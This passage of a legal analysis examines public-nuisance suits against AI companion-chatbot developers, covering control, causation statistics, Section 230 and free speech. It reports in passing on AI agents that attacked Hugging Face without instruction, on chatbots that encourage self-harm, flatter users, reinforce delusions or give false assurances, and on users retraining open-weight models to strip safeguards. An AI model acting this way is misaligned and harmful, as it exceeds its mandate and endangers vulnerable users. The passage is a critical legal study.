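OpenAI's best reply is that it controls the chatbot but not the user, who decides what to type and what to do afterward. The strength of this argument depends on what a judge identifies as the nuisance. The Oklahoma judges said the condition was opioid use and addiction, which no manufacturer could end by itself. OpenAI can make the same argument if a Florida judge says the nuisance is teenage depression, but not if the judge says it is a chatbot that encourages self-harm, which OpenAI plainly controls. New Mexico's judge in the Meta case took the second approach when he compared the platforms themselves to a factory. A state's lawyers would do well to describe the nuisance narrowly in the complaint, but Florida's complaint lists many harms.

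A developer that argues its chatbot is a continuing service rather than a product will find it harder to claim that it no longer controls the chatbot.

However, control can pass to someone else. If a buyer of the bankrupt Character.AI keeps the characters running, an order to change them will have to bind the buyer. The sale would not change the fact that the old company controlled conversations in 2025, but a claim against a company with little money and no servers is worth much less.

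### App makers and open-weight models

Many companies build companions on another company's model. They pay the developer for access, write the instructions that give the character its personality, and deal with the users. The app maker knows, or could find out, that a user is 13, while the developer may see only text from a business customer. But only the developer can retrain the model, and it can also cut off an app's access.

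Nuisance law can apply to both the company that runs a chatbot and the developer that supplies its model. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a person who runs an activity can be liable for a nuisance it causes, and so can anyone who takes a substantial part in carrying it on. Product liability has a narrower rule for suppliers of parts, who are generally liable only if the part itself is defective or they had a substantial role in fitting it into the finished product. In Garcia, Judge Conway let a claim based on such a role proceed against Google, which the plaintiff accused of helping to build its technology into Character.AI's app. A developer that merely sells access on standard terms has a better defense than Google had.

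Opioid distributors are a rough comparison, but AI developers have no federal duty to monitor the apps they supply that is similar to the distributors' duty to report suspicious orders. A state would need to show that the developer knew about a particular app, perhaps from complaints or its own monitoring, and kept supplying it.

The developer of an open-weight model has little more control over it than a paint maker has over paint it has sold. Once someone has downloaded the files, the developer can't see the conversations or correct the model, and the user can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Under the Rhode Island and Oklahoma rules, a nuisance claim against the developer would almost certainly fail. A California court might still ask whether the developer had promoted the model as a companion while knowing it was dangerous.

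A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public as a companion has the same control as any other host, because it sees the conversations and can change or shut down the service. Using a model that someone else developed does not protect the business.

Nuisance law bears hardest on developers that keep control of their models, including those that monitor conversations for signs of danger. A company could reduce its exposure by releasing a model and giving up control of it. Few would do so for that reason alone, since hosting is how they charge for the product, but judges should still hesitate to count every sign of supervision against the company.

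### The defense that the model acted on its own

Developers don't write a chatbot's replies in advance and can't fully predict them, so a company might say that the model caused the harm by itself. After Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly promised a grieving passenger a discount, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

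The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. If a plaintiff alleges that an AI caused harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not plead that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This applies to the model's developer, a company that retrains an open-weight model and the maker of an app that uses the model.

The bill was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no case in which a defendant had won with the argument. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would keep out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). A defendant can still argue that it did not cause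 the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly to blame.

Arguments about user misuse and foreseeability matter most in the companion cases. OpenAI answered the Raine family's suit by blaming their son's misuse of ChatGPT, and AB 316 still allows that defense. A company can also argue that a particular reply was unforeseeable, though that argument gets weaker with every similar complaint the company receives.

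AB 316 may matter more in California's own nuisance suit over the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out without being told to. OpenAI might argue that the statute covers only harm "to the plaintiff", and that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not the state. California would answer that the public is the plaintiff and that the danger to its networks is the harm.

Outside California, older law probably supports the same conclusion. In the opioid case, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma listed several nuisance precedents, including a 1950 case about a man who kept a vicious dog. Like a chatbot, the dog acted on its own, but its owner was still responsible for dealing with it.

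## Proving that chatbots cause harm across a population

A state that establishes a public right and shows that the developer controls its chatbot still has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. This is probably the weakest part of the states' case at the moment. Nuisance law makes causation easier to prove for a state than for a family, because the state doesn't have to explain any one person's illness. But the state needs good evidence about a whole population, and researchers have only begun to collect it.

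### What a state has to prove

When a family sues over a suicide, the jury examines one person's medical history, home life and conversations to decide whether the chatbot probably caused the death. A state suing for public nuisance must show that the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in harm to the community.

Lawyers who sue over toxic chemicals distinguish general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause an illness, from specific causation, which is whether it made a particular person ill. A state bringing a nuisance claim needs evidence of general causation and must also show that the effect is large enough to matter to the community.

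The exact test for causation varies by state. In the Meta case, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court took guidance from the state's standard jury instruction, under which conduct is a cause if it contributes to the harm and is "reasonably connected as a significant link" to it. The conduct need not be the only explanation or the most recent one. California's courts ask whether conduct was a substantial factor, which excludes causes that played only a negligible or theoretical part. Florida's standard instruction for negligence cases also requires that the loss would not have occurred "but for" the negligence. Florida's nuisance claim against OpenAI rests on a lack of reasonable care, so a judge there may well apply that stricter wording.

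### The user's own act

Developers will argue that a user who takes his own life, or attacks someone else, breaks the causal chain between the chatbot and the harm. American courts have traditionally treated suicide this way. Many make an exception if the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to the suicide, or if the defendant had a duty to prevent it, as a jail or a psychiatric hospital does.

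New Mexico's jury instruction says that only an "independent" intervening cause breaks the chain of causation. A user who does what a chatbot encouraged him to do is hardly acting independently. The developer has a better argument if the user arrived with a settled plan to kill himself and ignored repeated advice to call a crisis line. But it will struggle to call suicide unforeseeable if it trains its model to recognize suicidal users.

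The argument that suicide is the person's own decision is weaker against a state than against a family. Much of the harm that New Mexico proved against Meta was depression, lost sleep and demand for treatment, none of which depends on a single final act. Even for suicide, the question in a state's case is whether the chatbot raised the number of deaths. Each death involves a person's decision, but if a product leads more people to that decision, their decisions don't explain the increase.

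### The evidence against Meta

New Mexico's most important statistical witness was Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science. He analyzed the state's 2023 survey of middle and high school students, adjusted for the other risk factors it recorded, and reviewed published studies, giving priority to those with strong designs. He estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That is one in ten of all children that age, which implies that nearly half had a concern.

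Ward also estimated that 26% of cases of depression symptoms, 20% of anxiety symptoms and 15% of sleep deprivation were attributable to social media. Among middle school students with disordered eating, the figure was 40%.

In response, three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental-health harm. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticized Ward's analysis. The judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and thought the other three had looked at too little of the evidence. He preferred the approach of Ward and the state's other experts, who considered surveys, population trends, experiments and clinical experience together.

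That preference is reasonable in a civil case, where a plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the scientific one implied by "not definitively established." The judge's remark that Meta's three experts did not regularly treat patients is less convincing, since Ward's specialty isn't clinical either.

Ward's estimates cover all social media, not Meta alone, so the state relied on other witnesses to connect the harm to Meta. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that Meta's platforms specifically were a substantial factor, and school officials said Instagram caused them more trouble than other apps. A state with an estimate for chatbots in general would need similar evidence about ChatGPT.

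Ward could adjust only for risk factors that the survey asked about, and because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show by itself whether a student's depression came before or after the heavy use. Meta may raise these limits on appeal. The judge seems to have anticipated this, since he wrote that even without the percentages, more anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation were the "highly probable result" of Meta's design choices. A state could argue much the same about a chatbot that flatters users to keep them talking, but a developer would answer that this assumes what the state has to prove.

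The estimate that helped New Mexico win would have weakened a single family's case. If 21% of affected children would have been well without social media, the other 79% would have had a mental health concern anyway. A jury with only that statistic would have to find that social media probably did not cause any particular child's illness, so many courts want an individual plaintiff who relies on statistics to show that the exposure at least doubled the risk. A state can win with a much smaller effect if enough people are exposed.

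### Calculating the attributable fraction

Ward's percentages are attributable fractions. An attributable fraction is the share of cases in a population that would not have occurred without a given exposure. If people are either exposed or not, the formula is:

**attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))**

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If the risk among unexposed people is set to 1, the average risk across the population is 1 + p(RR − 1). The exposure accounts for everything above 1, so the formula divides that excess, p(RR − 1), by the total.

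No study has produced a reliable relative risk of mental illness from AI companions, so any calculation of the harm they cause across a population is hypothetical. Some figures exist for exposure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 8% did so weekly. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* puts the share of people who use chatbots for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%, though some of the underlying surveys covered only people who already used chatbots.

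The table shows the attributable fraction for a condition such as depression if chatbot use raised a user's risk by 25% or by 5%. Both percentages are invented.

| Share of people exposed | Relative risk of 1.25 | Relative risk of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 33% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| 8% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

For the middle row, the share at the higher risk is (0.33 × 0.25) / 1.0825, or 7.6%. In a state with 100,000 cases of depression, AI companions would account for about 7,600 cases at the higher risk and about 1,600 at the lower. At the lower risk, the developer would argue that its part was negligible. Whether the state had a strong case would depend on a difference in relative risk that few studies could detect.

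The attributable fraction depends as much on how many people are exposed as on how much exposure raises their risk. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which New Mexico used in evidence, says that up to 95% of teenagers use social media. At that level of exposure, a relative risk of about 1.3 produces an attributable fraction of 21%. If only a third of people were exposed, the relative risk would have to be about 1.8 to produce the same fraction. This comparison is rough because it treats exposure as all or nothing, but it shows why New Mexico's result would be hard to repeat with a product that fewer people use for companionship.

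The relative risk and the share of people exposed also have to describe the same group of users. If a state combined the relative risk for heavy users, who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, with the share of people who have ever asked one for comfort, it would greatly exaggerate the harm, and a competent opposing expert would notice.

### Why lonely users distort the numbers

Lonely people are more likely to seek out AI companions and to be depressed. A survey could therefore find more depression among users even if the chatbots had no effect, a problem statisticians call confounding.

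The effect can be large. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 3,000 are lonely. Depression affects 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others, whether or not they use a chatbot. AI companion users include 1,500 of the lonely people and 1,800 of the others, or 33% of the population. Among users, 630 out of 3,300 are depressed, or 19%. Among non-users, 970 out of 6,700 are depressed, or 14%. The relative risk appears to be 1.32, and the formula would attribute nearly 10% of all depression to chatbots, even though they cause none of it in this example.

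AI companion users seem to be lonelier than other people. In a 2024 survey of students who used the companion app Replika, about 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). If a state's expert compares companion users with everyone else, the developer can easily reply that the users may have been lonely before they started using the app.

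Researchers usually adjust for loneliness by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users. If chatbots make people lonelier, as several plaintiffs allege, this adjustment hides part of the harm. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring loneliness before people start using a chatbot, or by randomly assigning who uses one.

### What experiments have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the experiment that plaintiffs are most likely to cite, partly because some of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and became more emotionally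 dependent on it.

But participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot, so the finding about heavy use is open to the same objection as a survey. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year made participants as a whole slightly less lonely. People randomly assigned to personal conversations were a little lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot.

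Other researchers have tested the design choices that the states complain about. Kirk and colleagues altered how relationship-seeking a model was, and 2,028 adults then talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. Distress at parting from the chatbot was about six percentage points higher among users of the relationship-seeking versions, who also found the chatbot less and less engaging over the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to users' psychosocial health. This is good evidence that a developer can increase attachment by design. Because attachment isn't itself an illness, a state would still need to show that it leads to harm.

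Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks of conversations about personal matters. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot over the other two, mainly because they felt it understood them. A plaintiff could use that preference to explain why a company might keep a harmful feature.

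Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small change, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

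The study by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence so far that ordinary ChatGPT use affects people's social lives, but it is only partly about AI companions. More than 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which could have skewed the comparison. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day also did not benefit more from stopping. If the chatbot were causing the loneliness, one would expect heavier users to gain more.

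Developers have experiments of their own to cite:

- *AI companions and loneliness.* *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot over a week. On four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group.
- *Students' well-being.* In a trial at several universities, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with a well-being chatbot were in a better mood than a control group after six weeks, and their loneliness fell faster. The effect on mood was about a third of a standard deviation, larger than most of the harms that other trials have measured.
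- *Breakups.* *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting reduction in distress after one session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a failed relationship.

A chatbot that researchers build to improve well-being differs from one that a company builds to hold attention, and relief measured just after a conversation may not last. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a longer trial, compared 21 days of daily conversations with a companion chatbot to 21 days of word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Participants found the word games more habit-forming.

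A trial can find almost no average effect even if a chatbot seriously harms a few people. If a chatbot slightly improves the mood of a thousand users and makes five psychotic, the average change in mood will look reassuring. Trials that follow one or two thousand volunteers for a few weeks are also far too small to detect a change in suicides, and the largest trials recruited adults, while the gravest allegations concern children. Evidence of benefit matters when a judge decides whether the interference was unreasonable, but it doesn't disprove that the product harmed other users.

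### Evidence from long-term users

Experiments are short, but the lawsuits describe people who talked to chatbots for months. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to remain intensive users, and those who did had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

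The differences in well-being were only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being, so they can't show that losing contact came before any decline in well-being. A person who becomes unhappy may withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, and those who did had been unhappier at the start. The researchers corrected for this as well as they could, but a court would probably treat the study as support for other evidence rather than as proof.

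### Counting people in crisis

The largest numbers come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the categories overlap and that the estimates may change a lot because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. According to the Australian Psychological Society, the rates amounted to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, based on 800 million weekly users.

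These figures show how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many of those crises it caused. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The figures could also help OpenAI's defense if people who would otherwise have told nobody are telling a chatbot that directs them to a crisis line.

ChatGPT's replies to users in crisis would be useful evidence for a state. OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but it did not publish how common those replies had been. On a test of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated model met the company's own standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for the test, so the 27% doesn't describe everyday use.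 But a state can demand the real-world rate of undesired replies in litigation. Multiplying that rate by the number of users in crisis would give an estimate of how many received replies that OpenAI itself considers wrong. That would measure danger more directly than a survey of loneliness.

Clinical records are limited because psychiatrists know a great deal about very few patients. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for references to chatbots and found 38 people whose illness appeared to have worsened, most often through stronger delusions. The records covered September 2022 to June 2025 and contained more than ten million notes, according to PsyPost. Futurism reports that 181 of those notes mentioned chatbots.

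Thirty-eight patients is fewer than one in a thousand. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, calls that number "the tip of the iceberg" because staff don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. Aarhus University's *New research* also says that the study does not show direct causation, and that some patients used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

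Individual cases show how hard it is to isolate one cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. When she reached the hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. In both cases the chatbot may have made the illness worse without starting it.

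*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of these reports, concludes that the evidence supports hypotheses about how sycophantic replies reinforce delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Another review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, lists an expert commentary and a literature review among its numbered cases, so it covers fewer patients than its number of entries suggests.

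### How the evidence compares with opioids and social media

| | Opioids | Social media in New Mexico | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | Federal data on shipments to each pharmacy | A state survey of students' use; Meta's own user counts | Surveys with different definitions; company logs that are mostly unpublished |
| Who was harmed | Death certificates that name the drug | More than a decade of surveys and suicide data, plus testimony from schools and hospitals | Lawsuits, case reports and OpenAI's estimates |
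| What links the two | Well-understood effects on the body | Many studies, which Meta's experts disputed | A few short trials with small effects in both directions |
| Estimated share of cases | Disputed in court, especially for heroin and fentanyl | 21% of affected children aged 11 to 17 | None |

The opioid lawsuits were about who was responsible for the supply, since the plaintiffs never had to persuade a court that opioids cause addiction. New Mexico had a harder task because the effect of social media is contested, but it had years of data from before and after the apps became popular. AI companions have spread so quickly that a state can't yet show a long trend. Depression among New Mexico's teenagers was already rising in 2009, thirteen years before Character.AI existed.

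A state could start to gather the missing evidence by adding questions about chatbots to its regular surveys of students. Researchers with access to a developer's logs could also compare users' conversations before and after it replaces a sycophantic model with a more careful one. OpenAI could make this comparison now, and a court could order it to hand over the data.

States could also bring narrower claims. Proving that chatbots worsened teenage depression across Florida would require a kind of study nobody has done. It would be much easier to prove that a particular model regularly gave dangerous replies to suicidal users, because the evidence is in the transcripts. But the harm would be smaller, and the state would have to show that it was still large enough to count as public. Under either theory, a Florida judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before admitting the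 testimony.

### Several companies and several causes

Even good evidence would show that AI companions are one of many influences on mental health. OpenAI could point to other chatbots, social media, poverty, family conflict and isolation. The courts in the two leading decisions held that this kind of argument does not defeat a nuisance claim.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California lead paint case, the companies argued that each should answer only for its own share of the harm. The appeals court replied that "proportionality is not a causation issue". Each company was liable if its wrongful promotion of lead paint was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance. Judge Biedscheid adopted that reasoning in the Meta case. Although teenagers used YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, and criminals used Snapchat more than any other platform to extort children with sexual images, he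 held Meta liable because the companies had acted in combination. He considered the other companies' part only when he set the size of the fund.

*ConAgra* also shows the limits of the rule. The appeals court upheld the judgment for homes built before 1951 but not for newer ones, because there was too little evidence that the companies' promotions had led anyone to use lead paint in those. A developer could ask for a similar cutoff. For example, a state's evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, may not prove harm to people who started using a later model.

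The New Mexico judge borrowed a rule from personal-injury law to deal with causes of harm outside the industry. A defendant who injures someone with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if a healthier person would have been only bruised. New Mexico's children face more poverty, violence and abuse than children in many other states, and the judge held that Meta had to take them as it found them. The rule would help a state whose evidence concerns users who were already lonely or depressed, but the state would first have to prove that the chatbot made them worse.

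New Mexico has already attributed 21% of affected children's problems to social media, and it could still attribute some of the same cases to chatbots. A teenager might become depressed only because classmates bullied her on Instagram and a chatbot then encouraged her to hide it from her parents. Removing either cause would have kept her well, so she belongs in both fractions. The attributable fractions for several causes can therefore add up to more than 100%. An expert who assumes they can't will make a mistake that helps the developer.

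Small companies have the best chance of avoiding shared responsibility. In the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% of those who had used AI for companionship or support had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. A company like Character Technologies could argue that its part in a statewide problem was negligible, and compare itself with Johnson & Johnson, which had sold only a small share of Oklahoma's opioids. A state could answer that the company's users were younger and spent longer with its characters, but it would need evidence of how much harm came from its app.

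## Limits from federal law and free speech

A state could prove every element of a public nuisance and still lose because of federal law. Section 230 protects online services from liability for other people's words, the First Amendment protects speech, and Congress can override state law. Social networks have relied heavily on Section 230, but it protects chatbot developers much less because their own models write the replies. The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle, particularly when a judge decides what to order.

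### Section 230 and words the model writes

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". In the Meta case, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court applied a test that came originally from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The statute protects a defendant only if all of these conditions hold:

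- the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information;
- somebody else provided that information.

A chatbot that people reach over the internet is probably an interactive computer service, but a developer that invokes Section 230 will have difficulty showing that somebody else provided the information. A stranger who posts advice about self-harm on Instagram provided that advice, whereas OpenAI's model composes the advice that ChatGPT gives. Law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that the defense fails "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason also regards the chatbot as the speaker, despite crediting Section 230 with making the modern internet possible. The statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating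 information as its provider, so a developer can't escape liability just by showing that the user helped.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether Section 230 protects text that an AI composes. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that such text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

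Developers could use an argument that Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, make on behalf of social networks that offer advertisers generative AI tools. They argue that the company should keep its legal protection because the output depends on what the user types, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. That makes some sense when an advertiser asks for a fraudulent ad. It is less convincing when a teenager asks for comfort and receives advice about self-harm, because the teenager didn't supply the harmful part.

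Federal judges in northern California have drawn a similar line. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge held that a platform kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. But in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), judges found that Section 230 might not cover AI that enhances or rewrites advertisements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Bouck* concerned Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks in an alleged pump-and-dump scheme. Meta kept its protection in *Suddeth*, a companion case about how Facebook's algorithm spread the ads. The court later dismissed *Bouck* under federal securities law, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

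In July 2026 Google also failed to get a defamation suit dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The conservative activist Robby Starbuck had sued over false statements made by Google's AI. Lawsuits over AI companions involve a different kind of harm, but they also concern text that no human user wrote.

### User-made characters and text from the web

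Some chatbot output does include other people's words.

| What the user reads | Who supplied it | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A post on Instagram | Another user | Yes, unless the claim concerns Meta's own conduct |
| A ChatGPT reply that encourages self-harm | OpenAI's model | Probably not |
| The public description of a character that a Character.AI user wrote | That user | Probably |
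| The character's replies | The company's model, following the description | Probably not, but the company could contest it |
| A passage that a chatbot quotes from a website | The website's author | Probably |
| A chatbot's summary of several websites | The model and the authors | Unsettled |

If a Character.AI user names a character "Psychologist" and gives it a list of credentials, the company can fairly argue that it did not provide that information. The argument is weaker if a child asks whether the psychologist is real and the model's reply is yes. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A false assurance from the company's model would seem to meet that test, even if a user invented the character.

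Search engines are the closest comparison for chatbot text taken from the web. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google from a claim by a man whose name appeared in a search result next to words about an unrelated child indecency case. A company whose chatbot quotes a web page accurately could rely on that ruling, but a chatbot that rewrites the page and leaves out a warning has contributed something of its own. This matters less for AI companions than for search tools, because few of the conversations in the lawsuits depended on a quoted source.

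### Claims about design

A state can also avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company designed its service. Judge Biedscheid rejected Meta's Section 230 defense on this ground. He found no binding authority and relied on rulings from other courts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter to proceed. The filter displayed the user's speed and, with the app's reward system, allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Nevada's supreme court reached a similar result in 2025 in a case over features that allegedly kept children on TikTok.

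Massachusetts's highest court refused to dismiss the state's claims against Meta on 10 April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). The judges unanimously held that the state was suing over Meta's "own conduct" in designing Instagram and describing its safety. Goldman, who has followed Section 230 for years, objects in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the court went back to the statute's plain language after more than a thousand earlier decisions, which he regards as a sign that judges are working backward from the result they want. His criticism is stronger for Instagram, where the harm often comes through other people's posts, than for a chatbot. A state suing OpenAI could lose the argument about design and still defeat a Section 230 defense, because the words came from OpenAI's model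 rather than from other users.

Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed to exclude generative AI from the statute, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked the bill. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) said that the statute "almost certainly" does not protect AI-generated content. A developer might cite the failed bill as evidence that Congress wanted to keep the protection, but courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress did not pass.

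Losing the argument early can also be expensive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes a Ninth Circuit ruling that forces platforms to fight longer in court. EFF (2026) distinguishes immunity from liability, which an appeals court can restore after a trial, from immunity from suit, which spares a defendant the trial. A developer with only immunity from liability may have to hand over internal documents and have its executives testify before an appeals court considers its defense.

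*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which Judge Biedscheid cited, also shows how Section 230 and First Amendment defenses can conflict. The Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm had shown her ten-year-old daughter a video of a deadly "Blackout Challenge". The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. The First Amendment does protect a company's own expression, but a developer that claims its chatbot's replies as its speech gives up most of its Section 230 defense.

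### The speech ruling in Garcia

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court applied it to a damages award under state common law, and it would apply equally to an order to abate a nuisance.

Character Technologies made the speech argument in *Garcia*, the case over a 14-year-old's suicide. Courts have generally refused to hold artists and publishers liable for suicides that their work allegedly inspired. The company compared the case to a 1980s suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. "The medium makes no difference," the company argued, according to Courthouse News. It also compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*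 (2011).

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted part of the argument. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, though a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. The Supreme Court had similarly let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer.

She then said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had listed protected media without explaining how its output resembled them. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett had suggested that an algorithm is expressive when it carries out a person's decision to exclude a message, but might not be if it gives each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or if a language model judges which messages to exclude.

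Judge Conway left open whether the output of Character Technologies' models is speech and, if so, how much protection it would receive. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had found the models were not speech. The company sought an early appeal before the case settled.

Free speech advocates think the judge in *Garcia* was wrong. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the possibility that chatbot replies aren't speech unfortunate. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, described her analysis as "cursory". They have a good point about listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad, though the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights to assert. A higher court may well extend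 that reasoning to chatbots and protect people's right to read their replies, even if chatbots have no rights themselves.

### If a chatbot's replies are speech

A ruling that a chatbot's replies are speech would not end these cases, because the law punishes some speech. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, by phone and text, to kill himself. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide while keeping a ban on assisting it. A developer would argue that its chatbot at most encouraged a user, so a state would look for conversations in which the chatbot gave practical help with a method, which is closer to assistance.

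Courts can also apply speech protections without dismissing every claim. When a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation over false statements by ChatGPT, OpenAI won partly because it had warned users that the chatbot makes mistakes, according to ABA Journal. The judge considered what the words meant to their reader and whether OpenAI was at fault, as a judge would in a suit against a newspaper.

The next test may come from a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow responded that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the judge decides the speech question,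 both sides in Florida's nuisance case will cite the decision.

### Separating design from words

Because the law here is unsettled, states have reason to challenge an AI companion's features instead of what it says. Some features are much easier to separate from speech than others.

| Target | What a state might object to | Distance from speech |
|---|---|---|
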